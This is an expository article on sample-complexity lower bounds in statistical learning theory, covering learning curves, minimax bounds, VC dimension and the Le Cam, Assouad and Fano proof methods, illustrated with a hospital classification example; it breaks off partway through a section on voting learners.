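# Sample-complexity lower bounds: when a learner's error can fall no faster than a power of the sample size

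## What a learning curve is and what a lower bound says about it

A sample-complexity lower bound is a proof that no learning method, including any not yet invented, can reach a given accuracy on a class of problems with fewer than a certain number of examples. Such bounds are part of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs generalise from examples. The field began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular in the 1990s together with the support vector machine, a classifier that grew out of it (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, *Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008). Many of its lower bounds consist of the lowest error possible with any number of examples, plus a constant times a negative power of the number of examples.

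### From a sample to a learning curve

Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a patient will need treatment from the level of one substance in their blood alone. It has a sample of n old records, each with a blood reading and the outcome, and n is the sample size. A learning algorithm, or *learner*, turns the sample into a predictor. Here the predictor is a classifier, a rule that answers "treat" or "leave" for every possible reading. The hospital chooses in advance a set of candidate rules, called a class. For example, the class might contain all rules of the form "leave the patient alone if the reading lies between a and b, otherwise treat".

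A predictor's risk is its expected loss on a new case. With 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate on future patients. The training error, which is the share of mistakes on the old records, can be a very poor guide to the risk, because a learner that memorises its records may make no mistakes on them and still do poorly on new patients.

Some mistakes are unavoidable because two patients with the same reading can have different outcomes, and no rule that uses only the reading can be right about both. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's gender from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, the best guess at that height is "man", which is wrong 40% of the time. In general, let η(x) be the probability that the label is 1 when the measurement is x. The best possible rule predicts 1 wherever η(x)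 is at least one half, so its probability of error at x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). The average of this probability over all cases is the Bayes error. Clerical mistakes in the records have the same effect as real overlap between the groups, since both push η(x) towards one half.

The hospital's class may contain no rule as good as that. Perhaps patients need treatment at very low readings, at very high ones, and also in a narrow band in the middle. An interval rule would then make errors however much data the learner had. The best-in-class error, L*, is the lowest risk within the class, and the excess error is the learner's risk minus L*. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call L* the approximation error and the excess the estimation error. Only the estimation error depends on the sample size.

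Now let n grow. The learning curve, in the definition that Viering and Loog (2021) use in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, is the learner's risk as a function of n for one fixed distribution of cases, averaged over all the samples of size n that the hospital might have happened to collect. The average matters because a single sample can be lucky or unlucky. (Many people who work with neural networks use the same name for a plot of error against the number of passes through the data. Viering and Loog call that a training curve, and it is a different thing.)

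Conversely, the sample complexity is the smallest n at which a learner is guaranteed an excess error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee allows a failure probability of δ because a random sample may, by bad luck, consist of the same reading repeated. Leslie Valiant introduced this "probably approximately correct", or PAC, model in 1984. For rules with a single cut-off, an even simpler class than intervals, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough whenever some cut-off makes no mistakes. By that bound, 369 records are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of readings.

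### A constant plus a power

The bounds that concern us here have the form

risk at n ≥ L* + c · n^-b

where c and b are positive constants. More records of the same kind do nothing about L*. The hospital can lower it only by changing the problem, for instance by admitting more complicated rules or by measuring a second substance. The other term does shrink with n, at a speed that depends on the rate exponent b.

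Halving the second term, c·n^-b, requires multiplying the sample size by a factor k that depends only on b. Setting c(kn)^-b equal to half of c·n^-b gives k^b = 2, so k = 2^(1/b). Each further halving multiplies the sample size by the same factor again.

| Rate exponent b | Data needed to halve the excess error | Starting from 1,000 records | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2,000 | 10 times |
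| 1/2 | 4 times | 4,000 | 100 times |
| 1/6 | 64 times | 64,000 | 1 million times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | about 1 million | 10 billion times |

These are minimum data requirements, because the form is a lower bound. Halving the excess error also reduces the total error by less than half whenever L* is above zero. If L* is 10% and the hospital's classifier errs on 14% of patients, halving the excess error brings its error rate down to 12%.

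Measured learning curves have the same shape. In the early 1990s, in *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues modelled the test error of handwritten-digit classifiers as a constant plus a power-law term, estimated the parameters from runs on modest samples, and extrapolated to larger ones. For a modified version of LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, they used three smaller runs to predict the error at 60,000 images, and the error after the full training run was close to the prediction. Across three tasks, the harder ones had both a higher constant and a smaller exponent.

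A fitted curve supports a much narrower claim than a lower bound. It describes one learner on one source of data over the sample sizes tried. Even the constant it levels off at may be a property of the learner and not of the problem. Viering and Loog quote an exact case in which readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of needing treatment equals the reading, and the learner copies the label of the nearest old record. With n records, its learning curve is 1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)). The risk is already 34.4% with ten records, and it levels off at 33.3%. But the rule "treat above one half" errs only 25% of the time, which is the Bayes error here. Treating the flat end of the curve as the lowest possible error would therefore overstate that error by more than eight percentage points.

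The true limit is also hard to measure directly. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows a case where an earlier method's estimate of the Bayes error was higher than the test error of an actual image classifier. No classifier's true error can be lower than the Bayes error, so the estimate must have been too high. The earlier method needs the exact probability of each label, which nobody has in practice.

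### Which comes first, the learner or the distribution?

Most lower bounds of this form are minimax bounds, which means that for every learner and every sample size n, the assumptions allow some distribution on which the learner's expected risk is at least L* + c·n^-b. The distribution is chosen after the learner and n, so it can be different for each n.

Suppose 99 in 100 of the hospital's patients have an ordinary reading and need no treatment, while 1 in 100 has one particular unusual reading. Either all the patients with the unusual reading need treatment or none of them do. An interval rule can fit either possibility, so L* is zero in both cases. With probability 0.99^n the sample contains no unusual reading, and the learner can only guess whether patients with that reading need treatment. Any learner's expected risk, averaged over the two possibilities, is therefore at least ½ × 0.01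 × 0.99^n, so its expected risk is at least that high under at least one of them.

For this rarity of unusual patients, the floor falls exponentially, from about 0.18% at 100 records to about 0.00002% at 1,000. But the bound allows a different distribution at each n, and at 1,000 records the troublesome case is a reading that only 1 patient in 1,000 has. The floor is then about 0.018%, a tenth of its value at 100 records. If we choose the rarity to be about 1/n at each n, the floor falls like 1/n, which is a power law with b = 1, even though it falls exponentially for each fixed rarity.

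In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) describe the worst-case rate as the upper envelope of the learning curves of all the distributions, which is the highest error among them at each sample size. They point out that nobody observes this envelope in practice, because one would have to train on many data sources and keep only the worst result at each sample size.

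So a minimax bound is weaker than the claim that error on this problem can never fall faster than n^-b. No bound of this kind over all learners is possible for a single distribution, because one of those learners ignores its records and always returns the rule that happens to be best for this hospital. That learner has zero excess error at every n, though it would be useless anywhere else. This is why the bound has to consider a set of distributions.

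There is a stronger kind of statement in between, in which a single distribution, chosen after the learner is fixed, keeps the learner's excess error above the rate at infinitely many sample sizes. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) contrasts its own bounds, whose bad distributions vary with n, with an earlier result of Devroye's that uses the same distribution for all n. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026), which concerns sellers who set prices from samples of what buyers would pay, also treats bounds for a single distribution as a separate category from worst-case ones.

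### How rich a class is

The constant c, and whether a worst-case guarantee exists, depend on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points 0 or 1, some rule in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

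An interval rule gives label 1 to readings inside its interval. For two readings, 4 and 6, the interval from 3 to 5 contains only the 4, the one from 5 to 7 only the 6, the one from 3 to 7 both, and the one from 8 to 9 neither. These intervals produce all four labellings, so d is at least 2. No interval can contain the outer two of three readings and leave out the middle one, so d = 2. Single cut-offs have d = 1, and upright rectangles in the plane have d = 4. In these examples d equals the number of adjustable numbers in the rule, but this is not always true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of rules based on the sine function that has one adjustable number and infinite VC dimension.

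Shattering matters because a learner can't use the labels of some shattered points to infer the labels of the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if a class shatters a set of 2m points, then for every learner that sees only m examples there is a distribution on which some rule in the class makes no mistakes, but the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

For larger samples, the worst-case expected error is of order d/n if the problem is realizable, meaning that some rule in the class has (near) zero error. In the agnostic case, which drops this assumption, the best worst-case excess error is of order n^-1/2 in the sample size for every class of finite VC dimension. For classes of infinite VC dimension, this error does not go to zero, as Hanneke and Moran (2026) recall in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*.

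### Four things "hard" can mean

People call a learning problem hard for at least four reasons, and they act on different parts of the formula.

Noisy labels raise the Bayes error, which L* can never be below, and they can also slow the approach to L*. Devroye and Lugosi prove that worst-case excess error is at least of order d/n when L* is zero and at least of order √(L*·d/n) when L* is a fixed positive number. With interval rules and 10,000 records, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.02% when L* is zero and about 0.45% when L* is 10%, more than twenty times as much.

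A richer class has the same L* or a lower one, but its excess error is larger because the learner must use the records to eliminate more rules.

The opposite problem arises when the target lies outside the class. The middle band of patients who need treatment raises L* above the Bayes error. The hospital can fix this by allowing rules with two intervals, but that increases d. The best trade-off depends on the sample size, and a small hospital may do better with the simpler class.

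The formula for a minimax bound also leaves out computation, so the learner may run for any length of time. Valiant's original definition did require polynomial running time, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David deliberately separate the statistical side from the computational one, and most of the bounds here also leave out running time. This makes the lower bounds stronger, since they hold even for learners with unlimited computing power. It also means that a learner that matches the bound in theory may be too slow to run.

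### The usual assumptions

Unless stated otherwise, the bounds assume that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that new cases come from it too. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider independence reasonable for handwritten digits collected from many people, but badly wrong for drug discovery, where chemists pick by hand the few compounds they can afford to test. The bounds also assume passive learning, in which the learner gets random labelled examples and cannot ask for the label of a case it finds informative. Each bound applies to a stated class, and the same data can look easy or hopeless depending on the class. The bounds also assume that the learner has no information beyond the sample and the class. A hospital that borrows a half-finished classifier from a neighbour, or chooses which patients to follow up, violates these assumptions, so the lower bound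 for the original problem may no longer apply.

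## How a lower bound is proved

The hospital's rare reading already showed what a proof of a lower bound looks like: two possibilities call for opposite answers, and a sample often looks the same under both. Proofs for far more complicated problems follow the same steps:

1. Choose some distributions, all of which the assumptions allow, so that no single answer is good for any two of them. These are the candidates.
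2. Show that n examples from one candidate look much like n examples from another.
3. Conclude that every learner often gives an answer that suits the wrong candidate, and multiply the probability of that mistake by its cost.

Step 3 treats learning as a guessing game, which statisticians call hypothesis testing. Someone picks a candidate at random, hands over n examples from it and asks which candidate it was. Kandasamy's *Lower Bounds* explains that any learner can play by naming the candidate closest to its own answer. If the candidates are at least 2s apart and the learner's answer is within s of the truth, the closest candidate is the true one. So if good guessing is impossible with n examples, accurate learning is too. Picking at random doesn't weaken the conclusion, because a learner's worst error over the candidates is at least as large as its average error.

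### Two ways to measure likeness

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes x. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

When there are two candidates, with distributions P and Q over whole samples, the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q determines the lowest average error any guesser can achieve. The best guess for each sample is the candidate that makes it more probable, so the unavoidable error on that sample is the smaller of its two probabilities. Adding up these smaller probabilities over all samples gives 1 − TV. This is the sum of the best guesser's two error rates, so its average error is (1 − TV)/2.

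The difficulty is that TV is awkward to calculate for a sample of 10,000 patients. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is much easier:

KL(P, Q) = sum over x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average evidence in favour of P over Q, on a logarithmic scale, when the data come from P. Evidence from independent examples adds up, so n examples have n times the KL divergence of one. Two inequalities bound TV using KL: Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality of 1979, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)). Pinsker's is tighter when KL is small, but it gives no information once KL reaches 2, since TV can't exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 whenever KL is finite, so it leaves some room for error however large the sample.

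### The coin calculation

The method with two candidates is named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Suppose every patient has the same reading, and each needs treatment with probability either ½ + e or ½ − e. The hospital does not know which, and its n records amount to n tosses of a slightly biased coin. The right choice is to treat everyone in the first case and no one in the second. It has an error rate of ½ − e and the wrong choice has ½ + e, so choosing wrongly gives an excess error of 2e.

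The KL divergence between the coins, for one toss, is

(½ + e) · log((½ + e)/(½ − e)) + (½ − e) · log((½ − e)/(½ + e)) = 2e · log((1 + 2e)/(1 − 2e))

For small e, the last logarithm is about 4e, so the divergence is about 8e². For n tosses, the divergence is about 8ne², so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most about 2e√n.

If e = 1/(4√n), the distance is at most ½, so every test errs with average probability at least ¼. Each mistake adds 2e = 1/(2√n) of excess error, so the expected excess error is at least 1/(8√n) on at least one of the two coins. With 10,000 records, the coins have biases of 50.25% and 49.75%, and the bound is 0.00125, or an eighth of a percentage point.

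The exponent ½ comes from the square in 8e². The cost of a mistake is proportional to e, but the evidence in each toss is proportional to e². To hold the total evidence 8ne² steady as n grows, e has to shrink like n^-1/2, and the cost shrinks with it. (In terms of counts, the coins differ by 2en treated patients on average, and chance alone moves the count by about √n/2.)

Other relationships between the error from a mistake and the evidence in each record give other exponents. With the rare reading, both the error from a mistake and the chance that one record is enough to determine the answer are proportional to the rarity, so the exponent is 1. KL divergence is infinite in that case, because a patient with the unusual reading who needs treatment is impossible under one of the candidates, so the proof has to use total variation directly.

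The exponent is also 1 when the hospital estimates an average and its loss is the squared error. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* (Rogers, 2018) works this out for a normal distribution with variance σ². The evidence is again proportional to the square of the gap, but now the loss is too. The resulting lower bound is σ²/(21.7n), while the sample average has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The method therefore gives the right exponent, but its constant is about 22 times too small.

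### Choosing the gap

Nothing forces the prover to pick e = 1/(4√n). Any e gives a valid floor, and most give a poor one. For 10,000 records, the normal approximation to coin tossing gives these values for the best possible test, which is a majority vote:

| Gap e | Best test errs | Cost of an error (2e) | Expected excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 46% | 0.1% | 0.046% |
| 0.25% | 31% | 0.5% | 0.154% |
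| 0.376% | 23% | 0.75% | 0.170% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 2% | 0.046% |
| 2% | 0.003% | 4% | 0.0001% |

Making the coins more different makes each mistake add more error but also makes mistakes rarer, so the bound is weak at either extreme. *Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) describes the usual strategy as picking the largest separation that still keeps the testing error at a positive constant. The second row uses the gap from the calculation above, which gave a floor of 0.125% rather than 0.154% because Pinsker's inequality is slightly loose.

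A prover can also fix the gap and ask how many examples a given level of confidence requires. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality suits this question. It implies that the larger of a test's two error rates is at least ¼·exp(−n·KL), so a test that errs with probability at most δ under either coin needs n ≥ log(1/(4δ))/KL. For coins that land heads 55% and 45% of the time and δ = 1%, that is at least 161 tosses. Pinsker's inequality gives no information from about 100 tosses on. A majority vote needs about 540 tosses, so the bound again has the right form but is too low by a factor of about three.

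### Many separate yes-or-no questions

Comparing only two candidates often gives too weak a lower bound. Suppose each record lists the levels of d substances, which vary independently with variance 1, and the hospital wants to estimate all d averages, with the squared errors added together. The sample averages have a total expected squared error of d/n. But two candidates can only give a lower bound of order 1/n, however large d is, because telling them apart is a single yes-or-no question.

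Patrice Assouad's method, from 1983, asks d questions. The average level of each substance is either +e or −e, which makes 2^d candidates. The cost has to be a sum of d parts, one for each question. Let 2Δ be the least that any answer to one question can cost when we add its cost under "+" to its cost under "−". Call two candidates neighbours if they differ in one question only. Then

worst-case expected cost ≥ d · Δ · (1 − largest TV between neighbours)

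In the hospital's case Δ = e², and the KL divergence between neighbours is 2ne². Setting e = 1/(2√n) makes the distance at most ½, which gives a lower bound of d/(8n). The method recovers the factor d because the learner must make d separate guesses, and evidence about one substance doesn't help with another. The next section uses the same method, with labels in place of averages, to construct hard distributions for classes of finite VC dimension.

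### Many candidates far apart

Fano's method works even when the loss doesn't split into parts. It rests on an inequality that Robert Fano derived at MIT in the early 1950s for messages sent through noisy channels. Take M candidates, every two of them at least 2s apart, and let V be one of them chosen uniformly at random. Before seeing any data, the uncertainty about V is log M. The sample S reduces it on average by the mutual information I(V; S), leaving log M − I(V; S).

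A guesser who is usually right can't coexist with a lot of remaining uncertainty. Suppose that after each guess someone reveals whether it was right. That reveals at most log 2. If the guess was right, nothing remains uncertain, and if it was wrong, at most log M does. A guesser with error probability p therefore leaves at most log 2 + p·log M, and rearranging gives

p ≥ 1 − (I(V; S) + log 2) / log M

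The expected distance from the truth is then at least s times this. The mutual information in the formula is at most the average KL divergence between pairs of candidates, which is at most n times the largest KL divergence for a single example. With M = 2 the right-hand side is never positive, so the method needs more than two candidates to give a useful bound.

For the d averages, a standard lemma gives at least 2^(d/8) patterns of plus and minus signs, any two of which differ in at least d/8 places. Both log M and the KL divergence between candidates are then proportional to d, so d cancels when we compare them, and e² is of order 1/n, as before. The squared distance between candidates is of order d·e², so the lower bound is again of order d/n. With the lemma's numbers, the constant is about 0.0014 for large d, compared with 0.125 from Assouad's method.

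The choice between Fano's method and Assouad's is partly a matter of convenience. *Minimax bounds for estimation of normal mixtures* (2011) describes Fano's method as more general in a sense, but favors Assouad's when the form of the hard candidates is not yet known, because its yes-or-no structure gives some clue to how to build them.

Vehicle routing and similar planning problems become much easier to solve if the solver drops the constraints that tie the parts together and adds penalties for violating them. Good penalties can be learned from N earlier problems of the same kind. In *Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) used Fano's method to prove that the excess error is at least of order s/√N, where s is the number of dropped constraints. They built their candidates from binary patterns with one digit for each of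 these constraints. Their first guarantee for a learner was s^1.5/√N, but they then found that a simple gradient method that averages its steps reaches s/√N, which matches the lower bound. If the penalties only have to serve as a starting point for a further search, the best rate is s/N.

### How distance and number fix the exponent

Two quantities decide the exponent in all of these proofs: how fast the evidence per example fades as the candidates move closer together, and how many candidates fit at a given spacing. Suppose that for candidates about ε apart the evidence per example is of order ε^a, and that the logarithm of their number is of order ε^-k. By Fano's inequality a learner fails until n·ε^a catches up with ε^-k. Solving for ε gives

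ε of order n^(−1/(a + k))

The exponent is ½ for the coin, where a = 2 and k = 0, and 1 for the rare reading, where a = 1 and k = 0. A larger k gives a smaller exponent, because the learner needs more evidence to identify one candidate among more of them.

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives an example with k = 1, estimating an unknown probability density on the interval from 0 to 1. The density stays above a fixed positive level, and its total rise and fall is limited. The logarithm of the largest number of such densities that can be placed at least ε apart is of order 1/ε. With a = 2, the estimate's distance from the true density can fall no faster than n^-1/3, and the squared distance no faster than n^-2/3. Equivalently, as the guide states it, a squared error of δ requires at least a constant times (1/δ)^(3/2) examples.

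The exponent is 1/6 when k = 4 and 1/10 when k = 8. Such exponents arise when the unknown is a smooth function of many variables. In that case, the proof places a small bump, up or down, in each of many cells.

### Weak constants and contrived candidates

These proofs often give very poor constants, which matters when a bound is used to decide how much data to collect. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, calculated the best possible constant for agnostic classification. For large samples the minimax excess error is 0.16997·√(d/n), where d is the VC dimension. With d = 1 this is the third row of the table above, and the coin calculation's constant of 0.125 is fairly close to it. The best general theorem before theirs gave a constant of only 0.00087, nearly 200 times too small. The required sample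 size is proportional to the square of the constant, so that theorem understates it by a factor of almost 40,000. For an excess error of 1% with d = 1, the exact constant gives 289 examples and the older one gives less than one.

Kontorovich and Pinelis attribute part of the looseness of earlier bounds to Pinsker's inequality. They also found an error in a published proof, where a constant given as 1/8 should have been 512. Exact bounds exist for some simple problems. Kandasamy obtains the exact lower bound σ²/n for estimating the mean of a normal distribution by drawing the true mean from a wide normal distribution instead of from two points, but this requires a calculation that is rarely possible for complicated distributions.

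The candidates can also be artificial. The coins in the proof move closer to 50% as the sample grows, but a hospital has no reason to expect the true figure for its patients to do the same. If that figure is 55%, a majority vote over 10,000 records is wrong with a probability below 10^-20, so the floor of 0.00125 does not apply to that hospital. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes guarantees over a family of problems as "only as good as the worst case". They may be too pessimistic if the bad cases are extremely rare, or too optimistic if the real problem doesn't quite belong to the family.

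A lower bound on expected error can also fail to show how large the error gets on rare bad samples. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, consider estimating the mean of a distribution known only to have variance at most σ². The sample mean's worst-case expected squared error is σ²/n, and no estimator can do better. Yet for some distributions, its squared error exceeds 360·σ²/n with probability at least 1 in 1,000. An estimator that splits the data into groups and takes the median of the group averages has squared error at most a constant times 6.9·σ²/n with probability at least 999 in 1,000. Ma and colleagues therefore prove versions of Le Cam's and Fano's methods that bound the error at a chosen confidence level. In several of their examples, the lower bound is a sum of two terms. Comparing two candidate distributions is enough to prove the term that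 depends on the confidence level, while the other term needs Fano's method.

### One framework, and learners that choose their data

Yu (1997), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam*, connected Le Cam's method with Assouad's, and Assouad's with Fano's. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, derived all three methods from a single theorem, which also covers learners that influence what data they receive. An example is a hospital that picks a treatment for each patient in turn and sees only the outcome of that treatment. Such problems, called bandits, are awkward for the classical methods because the amount of evidence depends on the learner's choices.

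The theorem relaxes the requirement that no answer be good for two candidates. If the truth is drawn at random and the data are drawn independently of it from a fixed reference distribution, the learner's answer can be good only by luck, with some probability ρ. With real data the learner can do better than ρ, but only to the extent that the real data differ from the reference data. Fano's method measures this difference by KL divergence and has ρ at most 1/M. Le Cam's method uses total variation and two candidates, so ρ is at most ½, and a slightly more general form of it gives Assouad's method.

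The gain shows up in linear bandits, where d numbers describe each option and the average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Coming within ε of the best option takes on the order of d²/ε² rounds. An earlier general theory for interactive problems, which in essence extended the two-candidate method, gave a lower bound of only d/ε², too low by a factor of d. It accounted for the difficulty of exploring but not for the difficulty of estimating the d unknown weights. Chen and colleagues added a quantity for the estimation part. Where the set of possible environments is convex, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set, their upper and lower bounds agree up to polynomial factors. They also characterised exactly which bandit problems a learner can solve in a finite number of rounds, although their upper and lower bounds on that number can still differ exponentially.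 *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) combines the theorem with the approach of Ma and colleagues to give lower bounds for a whole range of confidence levels with one argument.

In reinforcement learning, a learner's actions affect the situation it faces next. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) judge algorithms for this problem against minimax lower bounds in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Even with finitely many situations and actions, researchers have settled the limits only recently, and not yet for every version of the problem. Algorithms that first estimate how the environment behaves match the lower bound whether the learner can query a simulator, must act in real time, or has only old records. Many classical algorithms that skip this estimate, including standard variants of Q-learning, need more data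 than the lower bound in some regimes. It is still unknown whether any algorithm of that kind can match the bound in every regime while still using less memory than algorithms that estimate the environment.

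## Classes of finite VC dimension: the bound and the learners that attain it

Lower-bound proofs for classification use hard candidate distributions on points that the class shatters. Each point gives a separate yes-or-no question, as Assouad's method requires. These lower bounds date from the 1970s to the 1990s. Finding learners that attain them took much longer, and the last gap for binary classification, apart from constant factors, closed only in August 2026.

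### The floor when some rule is perfect

Suppose the class shatters d readings. One of them is common, and patients who have it never need treatment. Each of the other d − 1 readings has a small probability p. For each rare reading, a single coin toss determines whether all patients with it need treatment or none do. For every outcome of the tosses, some rule in the class fits, so L* is zero.

As with the hospital's one unusual reading, a learner can only guess about a rare reading that its records lack. Over all d − 1 rare readings, this gives

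expected error ≥ ½ · (d − 1) · p · (1 − p)^n

The right-hand side is largest when p is about 1/n, where it is close to (d − 1)/(2en), with e ≈ 2.718. For d = 101 and a million records, about 37 of the 100 rare readings never appear in the sample, and the lower bound on the error is 0.0018%.

Devroye and Lugosi credit this bound on the expected error to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Haussler and co-authors. Other bounds give the sample size that a given confidence requires, which is more useful for planning a study. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that a learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples to be confident of an error below ε, and Devroye and Lugosi improved the 32 to 12. Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) pairs the 1989 result with an older bound by Blumer and co-authors, (1 − ε)/ε · ln(1/δ), which doesn't depend on d.

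For 1% error and 99% confidence, the improved bound requires 833 examples if d = 101 but only 9 if d = 2. Interval rules have d = 2, so the confidence term gives the larger bound for them, 456 examples. For very simple classes, the lower bound is close to the number of examples that suffices. For example, a hospital that uses a single cut-off needs at least 297 records for 1% error and 95% confidence, and 369 are enough.

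### The floor when no rule is perfect

To raise L* above zero, Devroye and Lugosi keep the same readings and make the labels of the rare ones noisy. Patients with a given rare reading need treatment with probability either ½ + c or ½ − c, and a coin toss for each reading again decides which. The best rule treats the readings with ½ + c and leaves the others alone. It errs on a share ½ − c of the patients with rare readings, so L* = (d − 1) · p · (½ − c). When c is small, patients with rare readings make up a share of about 2L* of all patients.

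That relation is why L* appears under a square root in the result. Each rare reading occurs about 2nL*/(d − 1) times in the records. As with the biased coin, the hardest c is of order one over the square root of that count, which is √(d/(nL*)). A learner that can't tell the two cases apart loses about 2c on a fixed fraction of the rare-reading patients, who make up a fraction 2L* of all patients. Multiplying the loss by 2L* gives a total of order L* · √(d/(nL*)) = √(L*d/n).

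Devroye and Lugosi prove that for every class of VC dimension d ≥ 2, every learner and every L* strictly between 0 and ½, some distribution with that L* has

expected excess error ≥ √(L* · (d − 1)/(8n)) · (1 − 2/n)^(2n)

The conditions are that n is at least 8(d − 1) and at least (d − 1)/(2L*) times the larger of 4 and 1/(1 − 2L*)². For sample sizes up to 2(d − 1)/L*, a lower bound of order d/n holds instead, as in the realizable case. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and later Simon, had already proved lower bounds of order √(d/n) with no restriction on L*, but the dependence on L* was new.

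For d − 1 = 100, L* = 10% and n = 1,000,000, which satisfy both conditions, the square root is 0.0011. The factor (1 − 2/n)^(2n) is close to e^-4, or 0.018, so the lower bound is about 0.00002, or 0.002%. This is barely more than the 0.0018% for L* = 0, even though √(L*d/n) is about thirty times d/n for these values.

The candidates are much harder than the theorem's bound suggests. Each rare reading occurs about 2,000 times, and c is 1.1 percentage points, which is as far as chance typically moves the share of treated patients in 2,000 records. No learner can do better than a majority vote within each reading, and that vote is wrong about 16% of the time. The excess error is therefore about 0.07%, some 35 times the guaranteed floor. The proof loses this factor when it bounds how much two samples overlap, so the theorem is informative about the exponent but not the constant. Kontorovich and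 Pinelis have the exact constant only for the hardest L*, which is close to ½. Their formula there gives a floor of 0.17% for d = 100 and the same n.

The bound is even weaker when converted into a sample size. For 1% excess error with 99% confidence, and the same d and L*, Devroye and Lugosi's formula gives a lower bound of only one seventh of a record. They call this estimate suboptimal. Their separate argument, which ignores d, gives a lower bound of L*/(4ε²) · ln(1/(4δ)), or 805 records.

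### One formula for the whole range of L*

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, combine these pieces into a single statement. For some constant c, every learner and all values of d, n, δ and L* within the usual limits, there is a class of VC dimension d and a distribution on which, with probability at least δ,

risk ≥ L* + c · ( √(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n )

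The two terms inside the large brackets are equal when L* is about d/n, so the worst-case excess error falls with exponent 1 while the sample is smaller than d/L*, and with exponent ½ after that. The table uses d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, and omits constants and the confidence term.

| Best-in-class error L* | d/n | √(L*d/n) | Sample size at which the exponent changes from 1 to ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
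| 0 | 0.01% | 0 | never |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.32% | 1,000 |

A problem with a small but positive L* can therefore look like a perfect-fit problem for a long time before its curve flattens.

### Why fitting the data loses a logarithm

The obvious learner returns a rule from the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the records. This is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. If L* is zero, ERM may return any rule that fits every record. With probability at least 1 − δ, in the version of the classic bound that Hanneke uses, its error is at most

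(2/n) · ( d · log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ) )

The lower bound has d where this bound has d log(n/d). For some classes, a better proof could not remove the logarithm, as an example shows.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible readings, and every rule in the class answers "treat" for exactly ten of them, so the VC dimension is 10. Suppose also that the ten readings that call for treatment never occur among this hospital's patients, while the other 9,990 are equally common. After 60,000 records, about 25 of the ordinary readings have not turned up. About 35 readings are then missing from the records, and the learner can't tell which ten of them call for treatment. It has to pick ten, because every rule in the class treats exactly ten, and on average seven of its picks are ordinary readings. It will wrongly treat about 0.07% of patients, which is about four times d/n.

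The logarithm comes from waiting for the last few readings to appear. If there are N readings, about N · e^(−n/N) are still absent after n records, and this number stays above d until n reaches N · ln(N/d). Until then, the error can be as large as about d/N, which equals (d/n) · ln(N/d) when n = N · ln(N/d).

Learning theorists call a learner *proper* if it always returns a rule from the class. ERM is proper, and in this example no proper learner can avoid the trap. A learner that may return a rule outside the class can avoid it by answering "leave" for everyone. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) remarks that this may seem counter-intuitive, since the correct rule is known to be in the class.

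### Letting several rules vote

It is harder to find a way of using rules outside the class that helps for every class. The general method is to fit several rules to different parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote.

Hans Simon supplied the main idea in 2015. Let h be a classifier with error rate r, and let g be a rule from the class that fits n fresh records exactly. About n·r of the fresh records fall in the region where h is wrong, and g is right on all of them. By the classic bound, applied inside that region, g errs there with probability of order (d/(nr)) · log(nr/d). The probability that both are wrong about a new patient is r times this:

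r · (d/(nr)) · log(nr/d) = (d/n) · log(nr/d)

If r is a constant multiple of d/n, the logarithm is a constant. So two rules with mediocre error rates are seldom wrong on the same example, provided that one of them was trained on fresh examples that the other got wrong.

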